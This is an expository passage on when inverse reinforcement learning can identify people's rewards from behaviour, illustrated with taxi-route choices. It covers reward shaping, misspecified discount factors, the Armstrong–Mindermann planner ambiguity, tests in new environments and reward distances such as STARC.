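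A reward with a few shared features, such as the 22 in the Pittsburgh experiment, can represent only a limited set of potentials. But a model with a separate parameter for each direction of every road segment can represent any potential over the junctions. A penalty on large weights then selects one of the equivalent rewards based on the size of its weights, which is unrelated to what drivers want.

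### What behaviour can identify

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, if each action has only one possible result, MaxEnt behaviour from a single start determines the reward of every whole path up to a constant. In the example, the difference in reward between River Road and Market Street is $\log(0.574/0.348) = 0.5$. If people choose as MaxEnt assumes, we can therefore infer from their trips how they compare whole routes.

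Identifying the rewards of individual steps is harder. Kim and colleagues consider paths with a fixed number of steps and no fixed goal, in a world where every state-action pair can be reached from every other. If the paths are long enough, behaviour determines the step rewards up to a constant exactly when the lengths of all the loops have no common factor above 1.

A chessboard shows why loops matter. Someone who always moves one square up, down, left or right alternates between black and white squares, so every loop has an even length. If we add 1 to the reward of each black square and subtract 1 from each white one, the totals for all paths of the same length from the same start change by the same amount, so behaviour stays the same. If the person can also stand still, these paths can include different numbers of black squares, and the ambiguity disappears. Kim and colleagues therefore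 advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value to design a maze where the mice can stay still.

Taxi trips don't fit these conditions. Route models condition on the destination, so they compare only paths with the same endpoint, and potential shaping doesn't change their predictions. It would if the paths ended in different places, because $\Phi$ would differ between their endpoints. However, taxi routes vary in their number of steps, so adding a constant to the reward at every step does change the predictions.

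Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study behaviour that continues indefinitely, with uncertain results and a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks the reward of each later step. They assume a person who follows the maximum causal entropy policy $\pi$ with temperature $\lambda$. For any function $v$ that gives each state a number, exactly one reward produces this policy and has $v$ as its soft value:

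$$\text{reward}(s,a) \;=\; \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $T$ is the probability of each next state. The formula rearranges the soft recursion, in which a person's choice depends on both the immediate reward and the value of the state it leads to. A driver may often take a turn because it is pleasant or because it leads somewhere useful, and we can't tell which from the policy alone.

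Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 300,000 states and three actions in each, the reward has 900,000 values. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only two independent numbers per state, or 600,000 in total. That leaves 300,000 of the reward values free, one for each state.

A finite record adds estimation error. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a method that estimates the policy from demonstrations, then reconstructs a reward by least squares. Its guarantees concern one reward chosen from those that fit, so they don't show that this reward describes what the person wants.

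Rare actions are a particular problem because the formula contains $\log\pi$. If people take an action 1% of the time and a model predicts 0.5%, the error in the action's estimated advantage over the alternatives is about 0.70 at a temperature of 1. But this error lowers the expected log-likelihood by only 0.002 per decision. Detecting a difference this small takes about 5,000 decisions in that state, so a score can be close to the best possible while the reward for rare choices is badly wrong.

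### Learning from a second environment

Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward in two environments can remove the ambiguity. If the environments' transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough, at most one reward explains the behaviour in both, up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the condition in terms of shaping. The ambiguity remains if different potentials in the two environments can produce the same altered reward.

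For example, the police might turn back half of the drivers who try to cross the bridge on foggy days, sending them home to choose again. If each attempt earns the bridge reward in the table, the original reward predicts that drivers choose the ring road 11.0% of the time, while the altered reward predicts 1.8% because it makes even a failed attempt attractive. About 50 choices would separate the two predictions by two standard errors.

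If the police turned back only 2% of drivers, the predictions would be 7.8% and 7.5%, and telling them apart would take about 34,000 choices. Cao and colleagues make the same point about their theorem, noting that small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward when two environments are nearly alike.

The fog test also depends on how the researcher records the altered reward. If drivers receive the extra 2 for reaching the far end, those who turn back don't get it, and the two rewards lead to identical predictions again. Potential shaping in this form leaves the best policies unchanged even when the environment changes, as long as the discount factor stays the same. But no driver in the original data turned back, so those data can't determine what reward a failed crossing should have.

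Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for the three standard models of behaviour: optimal choice, the action-based model and maximum causal entropy. If the model of behaviour is correct, the remaining ambiguity causes no problem when the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but the reward is not guaranteed to work in a new one.

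### When people do not choose as assumed

The theorems so far assume that people are noisily rational in exactly the way the model describes. When they are not, the reward with the highest likelihood can be wrong even if it predicts perfectly.

In a hypothetical town, half the drivers don't know about a new highway. The other half take it on 80% of trips, so it carries 40% of all trips. MaxEnt fits this share by giving the highway a reward 0.41 lower than the old road's. Its 40% forecast is calibrated, and no model can do better without distinguishing informed drivers from uninformed ones. But the informed drivers' choices imply that the highway's reward is 1.39 higher than the old road's. If the town puts up signs and everyone learns about the highway, its share will rise to 80%. The old forecast will then have an expected log-likelihood of −0.835, worse than the −0.693 of a coin toss.

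Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes about behaviour leave the inferred reward usable. They treat two rewards as equivalent if both rank all policies in the same order. This happens exactly when the rewards differ by a combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and a redistribution of reward among an action's possible results that keeps the average reward the same.

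A model's mistake about how people behave is harmless if their actual behaviour matches what the model predicts for a reward equivalent to the true one. For example, the model may assume the wrong temperature. If people are twice as random as it assumes, the learned rewards are half as large but still rank all policies in the same order.

A wrong discount factor is much more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024) find that even a mild error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. With discounting, harmless shaping takes the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, so two rewards that differ by $0.98\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ predict the same behavior under a model that assumes $\gamma = 0.98$. If the person's real discount factor is 0.99, that difference equals harmless shaping minus $0.01\,\Phi(s')$. For a place with a potential of 1,000,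 the extra term is a false penalty of 10 on every arrival.

Predictions in the original environment won't show that the researcher assumed the wrong discount factor. The theorem of Cao and colleagues applies to every discount factor below 1, so a reward that can take any value for each state and action can fit the same policy perfectly whichever factor the researcher assumes.

These are worst cases, and a potential of 1,000 is unlikely if the model has few features or penalises large weights. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which unrealistic models of behaviour caused large reward errors and more realistic ones reduced them, so better models of human planning are useful even though none will be exact. Errors in the map can cause similar reward errors, as with the wrongly marked road in Nottingham.

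### One behaviour, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that someone trying to learn both how people plan and what they want can't separate the two using behaviour. They define a planner as any rule $p$ that turns a reward $R$ into a policy. A planner and a reward explain a person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The observer in their argument already knows the whole policy and can predict every action, so the argument applies even when the predictive score is perfect.

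For any reward whatsoever, some planner produces the observed policy. Three explanations need almost no work to construct:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes, and the planner minimises immediate reward.

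Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the three above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the policy can generate it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The three explanations add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are all close to the minimum length.

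Simplicity also can't rule out a reversed reward. If $(p, R)$ explains the policy, so does $-R$ paired with a planner that flips the sign of its input and then applies $p$. The River Road driver could be someone who wants the slowest possible trip but reliably fails to get it. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every environment, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. But a navigation system that maximised the reversed reward would send the driver on the slowest routes.

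The simplicity argument's results hold only for programming languages that can express the basic operations briefly, because program length depends on the language. The weaker part of the argument is the claim that a sensible explanation of human behaviour must be more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this but don't prove it, and they point out that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational. The sign-reversal argument doesn't depend on this conjecture.

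MaxEnt fixes the planner in advance, so its output isn't arbitrary, but the learned reward is only as credible as the choice of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need normative assumptions that observation alone can't supply, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake.

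### Holding out environments

In practice, researchers can hold out environments as well as trips. Cao and colleagues connect this to Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so patterns from the old conditions may no longer hold. A reward should still predict behaviour after a road closes or an obstacle moves, as long as people still want the same things. A researcher can test this by fitting a model to trips from before a change, then scoring it on later trips without refitting.

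Some experiments have tested learned models in new places, but with different people. Kitani and colleagues transferred pedestrian cost functions between two car parks, and Google's researchers transferred route models between cities. A poor result in these tests could reflect a difference in people's preferences rather than a wrong reward.

What a good score shows also depends on the kind of change tested. If River Road closes, MaxEnt predicts that 82% of drivers will take Market Street and 18% the ring road. We get the same forecast from a table of past route shares by deleting River Road and rescaling the rest, so a correct forecast would not show that the reward added anything. The altered reward from the first table also gives the same forecast, because closing a road doesn't change the total reward of the remaining routes.

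The closure does test how people choose. If every River Road driver moves to Market Street because both routes use the same bridge, the shares will be 92% and 8%. The MaxEnt forecast would then be wrong, even though the original model matched all three route shares exactly. The error would suggest a fault in the assumption that displaced drivers spread over the other routes in proportion to those routes' earlier shares, rather than in the value placed on any road.

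A new road tests the reward more strongly. Suppose the city builds a second bridge of the same kind, leading straight from home to work, and the researcher assigns it the reward learned for the old one. The original reward predicts that 49% of drivers will use the new bridge, and the altered reward predicts 87%. The table of past shares gives no forecast. Changes that combine familiar features in new ways can therefore distinguish between rewards that no road closure could.

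Even testing people in varied environments can't distinguish a preference from a bias that produces the same choices in all of them. A driver who always overestimates how long highways take may behave just like one who dislikes highways. Showing drivers accurate travel times could help distinguish the two, but only if we assume that drivers notice and believe the display.

A failed test is also hard to interpret. Drivers may need several weeks to discover the best detour, so prediction errors in the first days after a closure could come from drivers not knowing the detour rather than from a wrong reward. Reporting the score for each week would show whether the forecast improves as drivers learn.

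### Comparing rewards directly

In simulations, researchers can compare the learned reward with the true one, although plain numerical distance is a poor measure. For instance, the two rewards in the first table differ by 2 on three of the four steps but produce identical behaviour.

Better reward distances ignore differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate review two earlier ones, EPIC and DARD, and develop a family called STARC. They measure harm by regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned one. Inverse learning error also measures this loss. EPIC gives an upper limit on regret. DARD accounts for how the environment responds to actions, but it was introduced without a proof of such a limit. STARC distances give both upper and lower limits on the worst-case regret, so a large distance means that using the learned reward could do real harm.

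These distances can disagree with held-out likelihood by design. Doubling all the costs in the three-route example lowered the average log-likelihood from −0.905 to −1.027, but the STARC distance between the two sets of costs would be zero, because both sets rank all policies the same way. In the highway example, the forecast is as good as possible even though the reward favours the wrong road. Likelihood is sensitive to the scale of the reward, which doesn't affect a planner that only seeks the best route, and it can miss a reversed preference, which can make that planner choose the wrong route.

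Researchers rarely report both a predictive score and a reward error for the same models. Snoswell and colleagues did so on their icy grid, using inverse learning error for the reward. Of the two older algorithms they tested, the 2010 one had a lower reward error than the 2008 one (597 against 634) but a worse log-likelihood (−365 against −336). This is weak evidence that the two measures disagree, because the 90% intervals for the log-likelihoods overlap and the group scored the training demonstrations rather than held-out ones.

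In the same grid, the simulated expert followed an optimal policy but reached the goal in only about 82% of episodes because of the ice. When the group trained the exact algorithm on all the episodes, its reward error levelled off above zero, even with more data. When they kept only the successful episodes, the error fell to zero. They didn't score the filtered model's forecasts, but a path model trained only on successes should underestimate how often the expert falls through the ice. The filtering that improved the reward would therefore probably have made the predictions worse.
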